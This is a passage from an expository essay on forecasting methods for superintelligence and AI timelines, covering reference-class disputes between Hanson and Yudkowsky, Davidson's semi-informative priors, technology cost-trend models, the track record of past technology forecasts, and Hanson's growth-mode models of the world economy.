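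The record of zero successes depends on where taw drew the boundary of the reference class. Several readers replied that the industrial revolution had produced a new world, and that some of the people who built it had known they were doing so. Nobody had compiled a list of the beliefs in the class. Forecasts of human extinction would show a record of only failures in any case, because nobody would be left to count one that came true.

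Hanson's reference class has dates and growth rates but very few members. Yudkowsky's has only two, and he did not want anyone to rely on it. He expected one AI system to improve itself rapidly and pull ahead of the rest of the world, but he thought that whichever class turned out to fit best would look obvious in hindsight. If he was right about AI, people would say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerated instead, they would say it resembled farming, and if nothing happened, they would compare the episode to a failed apocalypse.

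He also asked what evidence forecasters rely on when they use the outside view to end an argument. For a student's homework, the evidence is many records of when students planned to finish and when they did, and the new student is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many earlier draws. For AI, the evidence is a few growth rates from very different periods. The planning experiments therefore can't justify using those growth rates to dismiss arguments about how AI works, though this doesn't settle whether the growth rates or the arguments are better evidence.

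### How well tested are the ideas behind the comparison?

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never asked anyone to stop arguing. He had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's case and had offered much more than his projection from past growth. Yudkowsky accepted that he usually kept arguing, but held that Hanson had treated further discussion as suspect in the 2008 post by attributing it to vanity. Yudkowsky has a point about that post, because although Hanson told readers to keep an open mind, he also gave them an unflattering explanation for any disagreement they might hear.

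Hanson's more useful reply was that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Every forecast uses abstractions, which are general ideas such as "economy" or "intelligence" that leave out most of the detail. Forecasts near the outside end draw short inferences from visible features that many people have found useful, while those near the inside end use longer chains of reasoning about internal workings. Hanson wanted forecasters to ask how reliable and how ambiguous each abstraction is, and how well people have done with it before. He thought Yudkowsky's use of "intelligence" and "self-improving" needed this scrutiny.

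Hanson had already rejected the idea that a comparison needs a shared mechanism. In 2008 he said that social scientists often compare things through abstractions that don't describe detailed causes, and that he saw no sharp point at which growing differences make a comparison useless. Yudkowsky replied in 2010 that Hanson's standard did not settle much by itself, because someone doesn't win an argument just by saying that his abstractions are closer to the surface. Yudkowsky preferred to set aside the labels, list the underlying events and see how much he could infer from them about the new one. He thought that one could then infer very little about self-improving AI from the invention of agriculture.

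Both tests are worth applying, but neither man's forecast does very well on them. Economists have long used growth rates successfully, but mainly over years and decades within industrial economies. Comparing those rates with the growth of animal brains goes well beyond that use. In 2010, "self-improving" had hardly any track record as a basis for forecasts. Hanson's question still gives the two sides something to investigate, which proposing rival reference classes does not.

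In a smaller example from the same thread, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed whether aliens who picked up our radio signals would be dangerous. Hanson thought the obvious reference class was earlier contacts between civilisations. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't the trend towards more peaceful contacts as technology improved, which would suggest very peaceful aliens. Hanson accepted that more than one statistic was relevant, and that the absence of visibly consumed stars was weak evidence about how aliens behave.

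### Should forecasters stop saying "outside view"?

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the term had come to cover too many things. He had heard people use it for reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd of experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. People used "inside view" just as loosely, for anything from a detailed causal model to deference to a few trusted friends. He listed researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI would arrive under both terms.

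Kokotajlo complained that the weaker practices benefited from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. Someone who says "people here are biased towards early dates, so I'll move mine later" has chosen the size of the correction by intuition, without using a class of past cases, and may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" had anything to do with reference classes. He quoted someone who had said that we must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen an AI takeoff. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs.

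He recommended dropping both terms for good and naming the method instead. "Analogy", for example, would cover comparisons based on few cases or loose similarities, including most of those made in reference class tennis.

A reviewer on the same page criticized this advice as too absolute, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet those words are still worth having. The reviewer suggested that people just pause before saying "outside view" and ask others what they mean by it. In the reviewer's experience, the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo found the milder advice sensible but stood by his own because other people had told him the slogan helped. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and he suggested a poll.

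Another reader kept both terms because they help show whether an argument relies on patterns, as the practices on the outside list do, or on mechanisms, as those on the inside list do. This reader did not think either kind was generally better, and agreed that calling Hanson's growth argument "the outside view" had made it sound stronger than it was. In practice, this is close to Kokotajlo's position. The remaining disagreement is about vocabulary, and a forecaster who names the reference class and says how many cases it contains meets the main concern of both sides.

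### Combining several classes

If no single reference class is right, a forecaster can take a probability from each of several classes, weight them by relevance, add up the results and then adjust for causal knowledge. People do something similar when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. They combine online ratings, a friend's opinion and their own liking for a certain cuisine, and can then adjust for something they know about that evening, such as having just eaten a berry that makes sour food taste sweet. There is little evidence that this method improves forecasts. In the language-model experiments described earlier, asking for several reference classes improved accuracy less than asking for a single base rate did.

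Superintelligence is a hard test for it. Let the question be whether the world economy will begin doubling within months or weeks at some point in the next century. Suppose that taw's class of new worlds gives 1%, to allow for the possibility that the first success is still to come. For the growth transitions, Hanson, in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, had called such a change likely within a century if the pattern held, and he later put the chance of the pattern holding at between a half and three quarters. Call it 60%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is

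0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%.

Someone who gives taw's class nine tenths of the weight gets about 7%, and someone who gives it one tenth gets about 54%. The argument is now about how to weight the classes instead of which one to use. This is some improvement, because people can acknowledge that the other side's class has some value and see how much their disagreement changes the estimate, but they still need a way to choose the weights.

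The result also depends on the averaging method. Many forecasters prefer to average log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't, because this gives more influence to probabilities close to 0 or 1. With equal weights, the result is about 11% instead of 30.5%.

Before combining reference classes, a forecaster should check that they bear on the same question. Yudkowsky cited the third class, life and human design, to suggest that the change would be *larger* than other people expected. He was describing what might happen once self-improving AI existed, but the calculation treats his examples as evidence about whether it will arrive. Two events in roughly four billion years give a rate of about one chance in twenty million per century, and giving all three classes equal weight in the simple average lowers the forecast from 30.5%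 to about 20%. The third class should be left out of the probability and used, if at all, to think about the size of the change.

One suggestion in the 2009 discussion was to intersect the classes to get a smaller and more relevant one, which is also Reichenbach's advice. The overlap between predictions of a new world and transitions to faster growth would consist of advance predictions of farming or industry. There is no written forecast of farming, and at best a few people foresaw industry, so the overlap is relevant but too small to estimate a frequency from.

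Forecasters could answer Yudkowsky's 2005 complaint by fixing the reference classes before asking the question. It is late to do this for superintelligence, because most people who would choose the classes already know which forecast each one favours. They could instead fix a general rule for choosing and weighting classes, test it on old technology forecasts whose outcomes are known, and then apply it unchanged to superintelligence. Success on the old forecasts would be some reason to trust the rule. But most of those forecasts would concern much smaller changes, so people would still have to judge whether superintelligence is similar enough for the rule to apply. *The Outside View isn’t magic* similarly argues that even an ordinary project needs the right class before the method can help.

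Causal knowledge can still move the combined figure, but it is hard to say how far. Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula depends on how well such predictions have matched outcomes in the past, and nobody has that record for events of this kind. The 1% is a guess at the share of forecasts of radical change that came true, and the dataset Hanson proposed in 2005 would at least help to estimate it. If the share were 10%, the simple average would rise only from 30.5% to 35%, but averaging the log odds would give 29% instead of 11%.

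## How can past technologies yield a probability or a date for a new one?

A forecaster who wants a firmer number than that 1% can count the years of effort that have failed to produce the technology, extend the cost trends of technologies that already exist, or check how often earlier technology forecasts came true. All three are outside-view methods, but they need different data and answer slightly different questions.

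### Counting years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began at a meeting at Dartmouth. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

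One simple method is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially treated every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the sun rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same reasoning, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of getting it in 2021 was 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 20%.

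This rule would have given AI researchers an implausibly high chance of success, at 50% in their first year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, and rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month instead of a year. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose *p*, the chance that the first trial succeeds.

Let *q* be the unknown chance of success in each trial. The forecaster gives each possible *q* a weight proportional to (1 − *q*)^(*b* − 1), so a larger *b* favours lower chances. With these weights *q* averages 1/(*b* + 1). This has to equal *p*, so *b* + 1 = 1/*p*. A failure has probability 1 − *q*, so *n* failures in a row multiply each weight by (1 − *q*)^*n*. The weights keep the same form with *b* + *n* in place of *b*, and the average becomes 1/(*n* + *b* + 1). In terms of *p*:

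chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(*n* + 1/*p*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *p* is 1/2. To get the chance of success within the next *k* trials, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

chance of success within *k* trials = *k*/(*n* + 1/*p* + *k* − 1).

Davidson's central choice for *p* is 1/300 a year, which implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years. Counting from 1956, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364, and the chance by the end of 2036 was

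16/(64 + 300 + 15) = 4.2%.

The 64 failures make little difference here, since the probability would be 5.1% without them. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. The choice of *p* matters far more. The probability is 8.9% if *p* is 1/100 and 1.5% if *p* is 1/1000.

Davidson drew on four reference classes to choose *p*:

| Reference class | What he took from it | Yearly chance |
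|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Developments that transformed work and society | About two so far | Below 1/130 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Perhaps ten, with fewer than one likely to arrive every twenty years | Below 1/100 |
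| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they tend to stay open | About 1/170 |

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. The class he finds most relevant is a list of successes, so it provides little evidence about how many fields failed, although he tried to allow for this in the cautious estimate.

### Changing what counts as a trial

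A calendar year is an odd unit of effort for a field that has grown so quickly. In another version of the calculation, a trial is a 1% increase in all the researcher-years that people have ever put into AI. Davidson set the first-trial chance so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same answer as before. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year. At that rate, one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as 159 and the next 16 as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

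40/(159 + 300 + 39) = 8%.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. Davidson assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 then came out at about 7% if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 13% if it reached $100 billion. His central estimate for this version was higher, at 15%, because he gave half the weight to variants that exclude most of the past failures by counting only from when computers were roughly powerful enough to run something like a human brain. Combining all the versions, he arrived at about 8%, and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

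A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method on LessWrong, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one whose probability is informative about later trials. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic but argues that they hardly affect the result. He tried a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years, and kept the chance of success within the first century at 25%, as before. The forecast rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It therefore depends mostly on the chance of success assigned to the first century, which is still a judgement.

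A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't account for visible progress. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will give a 10/379 (2.6%) chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036, regardless of how much AI has progressed since 2020. Davidson meant his figures as a prior, a starting probability to update on other evidence. In 2021 he thought the evidence should lower the near-term figures, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

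To update a prior, a forecaster multiplies its odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not. A prior of 2.6% becomes 21% if the progress we have seen is ten times as likely in the first case, and 58% if it is fifty times as likely. Choosing that factor requires judging how close present systems are to AGI, which the forecaster deliberately left out of the prior.

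### Extending the trends of many technologies

Forecasters have much more data on technologies that people already make and sell. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 of them, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They treated each one as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock.

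The drift is the technology's average yearly change. A shock shifts all later costs too, because nothing pulls the technology back to its old trend line. To forecast, they averaged the yearly changes over the last *m* years and assumed that the same change would continue for *τ* more. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

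(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The *τ*²/*m* comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which is repeated every year. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the size of the shocks from the same few years of data. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 2.4 for a forecast one year ahead, 60 for ten years and 200 for twenty. The square roots of these values give the typical error, which grows from about one and a half ordinary yearly shocks at one year to about fourteen at twenty. With sixteen yearly changes, the twenty-year error is only about seven.

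Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, each from five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but were about twice as large. They explained the gap by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. They set the carry-over, *θ*, at 0.63 because that value matched the errors, so the match in overall size is not an independent test. The fit across horizons is more impressive, because a single value worked for nearly all twenty.

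With the carry-over, the expected squared error for a long record is approximately

[−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] / (1 + *θ*²).

Farmer and Lafond used this to forecast the price of solar panels. A panel cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, its drift over the previous 33 years was −0.10, and the standard deviation of its shocks was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

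$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15.

The error formula gives 47.4, so the standard deviation of the log price is 0.15 × √47.4 = 1.03. The price has about a two in three chance of ending up between 5 and 42 cents. The probability of no progress at all is about 5%, because the log price would have to end up at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the forecast. Without the carry-over, the probability would be about 1%.

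Many forecasters prefer Wright's law, which links falling costs to the total number of units produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both rules in a similar way. When one rule's forecast for a technology was too optimistic, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

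The hindcasts may make trends look somewhat more dependable than they are, because Farmer and Lafond picked the 53 improving technologies by looking at each complete record, which nobody could have done at the time. Even so, progress was slightly slower than predicted beyond eleven years, where they had less data. They found little sign of shocks far larger than a normal distribution would predict, but their data can't show how often entirely new kinds of products appear.

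The method can only estimate when a trend will reach a given level. If a rival source of power starts at a third of the price of solar panels and never gets cheaper, and panel prices fall at a continuous rate of 10% a year, panels should match the rival's price in (ln 3)/0.10 years, or about eleven years. To date an unbuilt technology this way, a forecaster has to say what level of an existing trend would make it possible.

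### How earlier forecasts turned out

A forecaster can also check how often similar dated predictions have come true. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, unlike those of the students and builders who predicted their own work.

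According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), this research for the US Defense Department began with 310 checkable forecasts. Carie Mullins, who also worked on the paper with Fye, later expanded the sample to 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods in the larger sample beat a random guess. But the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, so even a good method and a short horizon do not guarantee an accurate forecast.

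Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye's team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did. The window widens with the horizon, so long-range forecasts did worse despite having more room for error. If someone in 2026 predicts a new machine for 2046, and the prediction is typical of this sample, the machine has about a one in seven chance of arriving between 2040 and 2052. Forecasts were too early as often as too late, so the record gives no reason to move the predicted date.

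Kott and Perconti's own results look far better. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. A prediction counted as correct if, by 2020, any country had a tested system, had one in experimental use, or offered one for sale. Partly correct predictions received partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

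This doesn't contradict the 14%, because the marking was much more lenient. A prediction still earned full marks if the technology arrived fifteen years early, while Fye's team would have counted that prediction as a miss. Kott and Perconti also removed the original authors' caveats and left out vague predictions. They had no measure of how hard each prediction was, and some, such as precision-guided mortar rounds, may have looked fairly safe in the 1990s. They also didn't count important technologies that the original authors failed to predict, which they call a far more profound limitation than the difficulties of marking.

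Similar problems affect the dispute about how accurate twentieth-century futurists were. The press praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 without systematically counting how many were right, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil has marked most of his own predictions as correct. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports a stricter test, in which a panel judged Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

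| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues: dated technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright: 100 innovations, predicted 33 years ahead | Panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
| Kott and Perconti: 81 military technologies, predicted 20 to 30 years ahead | Working system by 2020, with part marks | 76% overall, 87% for information technology, 65% for physical technology |
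| Parente and Anderson-Parente: 18 scenarios for mental health care, predicted 30 years ahead | Scenario happened or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |

The mental health study is small, but its score is easier to interpret. Half of its 18 scenarios were supposed to happen and half were not, so guessing by coin toss would have got about 9 right. The forecasters got 13 right, and coin-toss guessing would do at least that well only about 5% of the time.

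Fye's team also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, so computing stands out in three of the four studies. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing had steady trends in capability and cost that forecasters could extend. If so, the accuracy of these forecasts is evidence for forecasting from trends, and weaker evidence of how well people foresee new kinds of machines.

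### Predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates were often fifty years apart. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions whose dates had passed showed a similar pattern. The paper's best-known conclusion was that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable.

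That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they took for "is this person an expert?" seems to have recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

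| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Although the data are sparse, people trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* favours the second explanation and puts the resulting bias at decades. It also suggests that people publish early dates more readily than late ones. Public predictions are therefore a poor sample of what researchers believed.

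The finding about failed predictions still holds after the correction, but it is weaker than it sounds. By 2012, only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed, so those with short horizons were more likely to be counted as failures. The fifteen failures show that some people predicted dates that were too early, but we can't infer from them how the other eighty predictions would turn out.

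### How much must the new case resemble the old ones?

Davidson's method requires only that AGI be about as hard to achieve as various past ambitions, even if for entirely different reasons, so he can apply it to something nobody has built. But because the cases share so little, his preferred range for *p* spans a factor of ten, and he thinks values outside that range could also be reasonable.

Farmer and Lafond assume that the costs of all technologies follow the same kind of random walk, each with its own drift and shocks. They could test this only on technologies with a cost record, which is also what they use to estimate the drift. Solar panels and nuclear power both entered practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013, panels had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while electricity from nuclear plants had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in 1958 had no cost history from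 which to predict this difference.

A track record is a good guide to a new forecast only if the forecaster and the question resemble those in the record. Someone who applies the 14% to a prediction of AGI assumes that AGI is about as hard to date as the smaller advances in the sample. The figure could be too low for someone with better data or methods than earlier forecasters had, and too high if AGI is harder to foresee.

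Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between technologies that need only "grind", meaning a great deal of work and money, and those that need a new insight. They think people predict grind fairly well, though the overruns on railways and dams suggest this is too optimistic. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It was still unproven when they wrote, and its age was almost the only evidence of when a proof might come.

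If AGI needs only more computation, a forecaster can extend the trend in the cost of computation to get a date with error bars. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many people did this without showing that computation was enough. If AGI also needs a new idea, a small yearly chance like Davidson's describes the situation better, because the cost trend can't be used to predict when someone will have that idea.

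## What did Hanson infer from the doubling times of the world economy?

A cost trend covers one technology, but the growth of the whole economy reflects every idea people have put to use. A forecaster can therefore ask how long the economy took to double in each era, and how abruptly one era gave way to the next. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that growth had sped up more than a hundredfold at least twice. He calculated that another such speedup would leave the world economy doubling about every two weeks, and he thought this likely within a century.

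Hanson revised the paper several times. The figures here come from the May 2000 revision, which sets out the data, two models and a forecast from each. In his December 2000 abstract, he describes the same two models more cautiously, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new era with a doubling time of days.

### Two million years in 54 points

Economists have direct estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, for only the last century or two. For earlier dates, Hanson used estimates that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population data. Populations living near subsistence tend to grow faster when income per person is higher. De Long assumed this relation was linear, so he could estimate income per person from the population growth rate and multiply it by population to get gross world product.

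Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, De Long had used three population estimates that a single author published in 1960, and Hanson replaced them with two newer ones. The first, from a study of genetic evidence, is about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC. The second is about half a million people at some time between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points and measures the economy by the number of people it could support at subsistence.

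Two of those points cover all but the last 12,000 years. If there were about 4 million people by 10,000 BC, as Hanson later wrote, the population had grown 400-fold in 1.99 million years. That is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Steady growth at this pace would have given about 430,000 people in 750,000 BC, close to the half million he entered. But the population could have crashed and recovered many times between the two points without leaving a trace in the series. The genetic study only failed to reject exponential growth.

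A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, wondered whether the estimates of world product were independent of the exponential curves he fitted to them. The curves can be checked against dozens of points for the farming and industrial eras, but steady growth in the hunting era is close to an assumption.

### Adding up growth modes

Hanson's simpler model treats the world economy as several economies added together, each growing at its own constant rate:

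world product = *A*₁ × 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *A*₂ × 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + …

Here *t* is time in years, each *T* is a doubling time and each *A* is a starting size. A slow-growing term can be the largest for thousands of years while a faster one is still too small to notice. When the faster term catches up, it soon makes up nearly all of the total, and the economy then grows at that term's rate. Hanson calls a long period of growth at one roughly constant rate a growth mode.

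Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times of the exponential terms to minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of world product. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for a smoothly accelerating hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.7 |
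| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 by 2000 |

The last column shows how much each term added to what the earlier terms alone would have produced. Most famous inventions do not appear in the table because they did not change the growth rate for long. Hanson (2004), in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, gave fire, writing, cities, printing presses and electricity as examples.

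Hanson could not say what the unnamed mode was. He thought it appeared in the fit mainly because growth sped up too gradually between 1700 and 1900 to be a simple sum of farming and industry. When he tried three terms instead of four, the fit was visibly worse.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) also points out that, taken literally, the sum implies that every term has been growing since the start, so the makings of the industrial revolution were already present among our ape-like ancestors. If the industry term halves every 15 years going back from 1903, it falls below one person's subsistence by the fifteenth century. The formula describes the totals better than it describes their components.

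### Sharp and gradual transitions

To allow for a gradual transition without an extra mode, Hanson replaced the sum with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The old mode is *x*, the new mode is *y*, and the number *a* controls how sharply the economy switches between them. With *a* = 1 this is the ordinary sum. As *a* gets very large, *C* becomes whichever of the two is bigger, so the switch is instant. In between, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

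*y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*).

When the new mode is four times the size of the old one, its weight is 80% if *a* is 1. The weight is 97% if *a* is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming, and only 53% if *a* is 0.094, his estimate for the arrival of industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | | 16 | |
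| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 | 9.2 by 2000 | 0.094 |

With these figures, the weight on farming rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doublings. The same change for industry takes about 430 years, roughly from 1800 to 2230, or 68 of industry's doublings. Hanson explained the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so one way of life replaced the other, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories improved farming.

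The CES model has an average error of 1.7% and as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum, so the data give little reason to prefer one over the other. But the four-term sum implies that the world finished its move to industrial growth long ago and that the economy will go on doubling every 15 years. Under the CES model, the world was still in the middle of that move in 2000, and growth should keep rising until the economy doubles every 6.3 years.

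This puts the start of industry's dominance in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of "industry". Hanson suggested that the new mode might instead be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. As a weak hint of this, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

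### Working out the next doubling time

The forecast takes the size of past speed-ups and applies it to industry. Between farming and industry, the doubling time fell from 909 years to 6.3:

909 / 6.3 = 144, or about 2^7.2.

The doubling time halved about 7.2 times. If it halves 7.2 times again, the result is

6.3 years / 144 = 0.044 years, or 16 days.

The step from hunting to farming was larger, at 246 times, and gives nine days.

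Hanson's remaining comparison comes from animals. The largest animal's mass had doubled about every 70 million years since the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common in the fossil record. Brain volume relative to body volume (raised to the power of 2/3) had doubled about every 50 million years. The growth rates add up, with the first multiplied by 2/3:

1/50 + (2/3)/70 = 0.0295 doublings per million years,

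which is one doubling of the largest brain every 34 million years. Human numbers then grew 152 times faster than brains had, and a speed-up of that size would bring industry's doubling time down to 15 days. In Hanson's rounding, the three comparisons give 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate.

The precision of the forecast depends on the CES model. In the four-term sum, the unnamed mode splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, one of about 15 times and one of about 4. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by each of the four past steps gives new doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. A model that fits the same data almost equally well therefore allows for a next era in which the economy doubles only every four years, or grows 19% a year. That growth would be extraordinary, but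 far slower than a doubling every two weeks.

### Working out the date

Hanson dated the next transition by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. In the CES model, industry had gone through 9.2 doublings by 2000, the most recent of which took about 15 years each. It had therefore passed farming's total of 7.6 in 1976 and hunting's total of 8.9 in about 1996. To match the 16 doublings of animal brains, it needed another 6.8. These would take about 100 years at the old pace, but growth speeds up in the model, so they take only 72 and end in 2072.

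He also tried counting a mode's doublings only from the time when it becomes dominant. Industry then starts from zero in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years:

- as many doublings as farming: 2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 = 2068;
- as many as hunting: 2020 + 8.9 × 6.3 = 2076;
- as many as brains: 2020 + 16 × 6.3 = 2121.

Hanson's own dates, from unrounded figures, are each a year earlier.

| Model and what stays constant | Dates from earlier economic modes | Date from brains |
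|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum, growth in world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth in world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, growth of the mode while it dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The dates span two centuries, and counting doublings differently moves the CES dates based on farming and hunting by about 80 or 90 years. Within the CES model, the estimate of the next doubling time is much less sensitive to such choices, but it is still sensitive to which of the two models is used.

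### How the forecast changed

Hanson first announced the idea in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list. He wrote that the economy might switch within about 50 years to a mode that doubled in anything from a month to four years. In March 2000 he wrote in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* that he basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. In 2004 he gave a doubling time of 7 to 16 days, starting within about seventy years.

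The 2004 essay also describes how such a transition might feel if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution. Suppose the economy grows by 6% in 2039 and 2040, with growth normally varying by half a percentage point either way. Growth rises in 2041, but by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. It is then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Over those five years the economy becomes nearly 28 times as large. Even a transition this gradual would leave people very little time between noticing it and living with its results.

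In a 2008 article for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that past transitions had sped up growth between 60 and 250 times. The lower figure came from comparing farming with the 15-year doubling time that economists had observed. He concluded that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. That range doesn't quite match the speedups, because dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. Starting instead from the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the article does not mention, gives roughly a week to a month.

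At the start of the article, Hanson expected a change more dramatic than farming or industry. He said on his blog that this was a bit too bold. In the last draft he sent to the magazine, he had written that a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic" as the earlier ones.

### Why machine intelligence?

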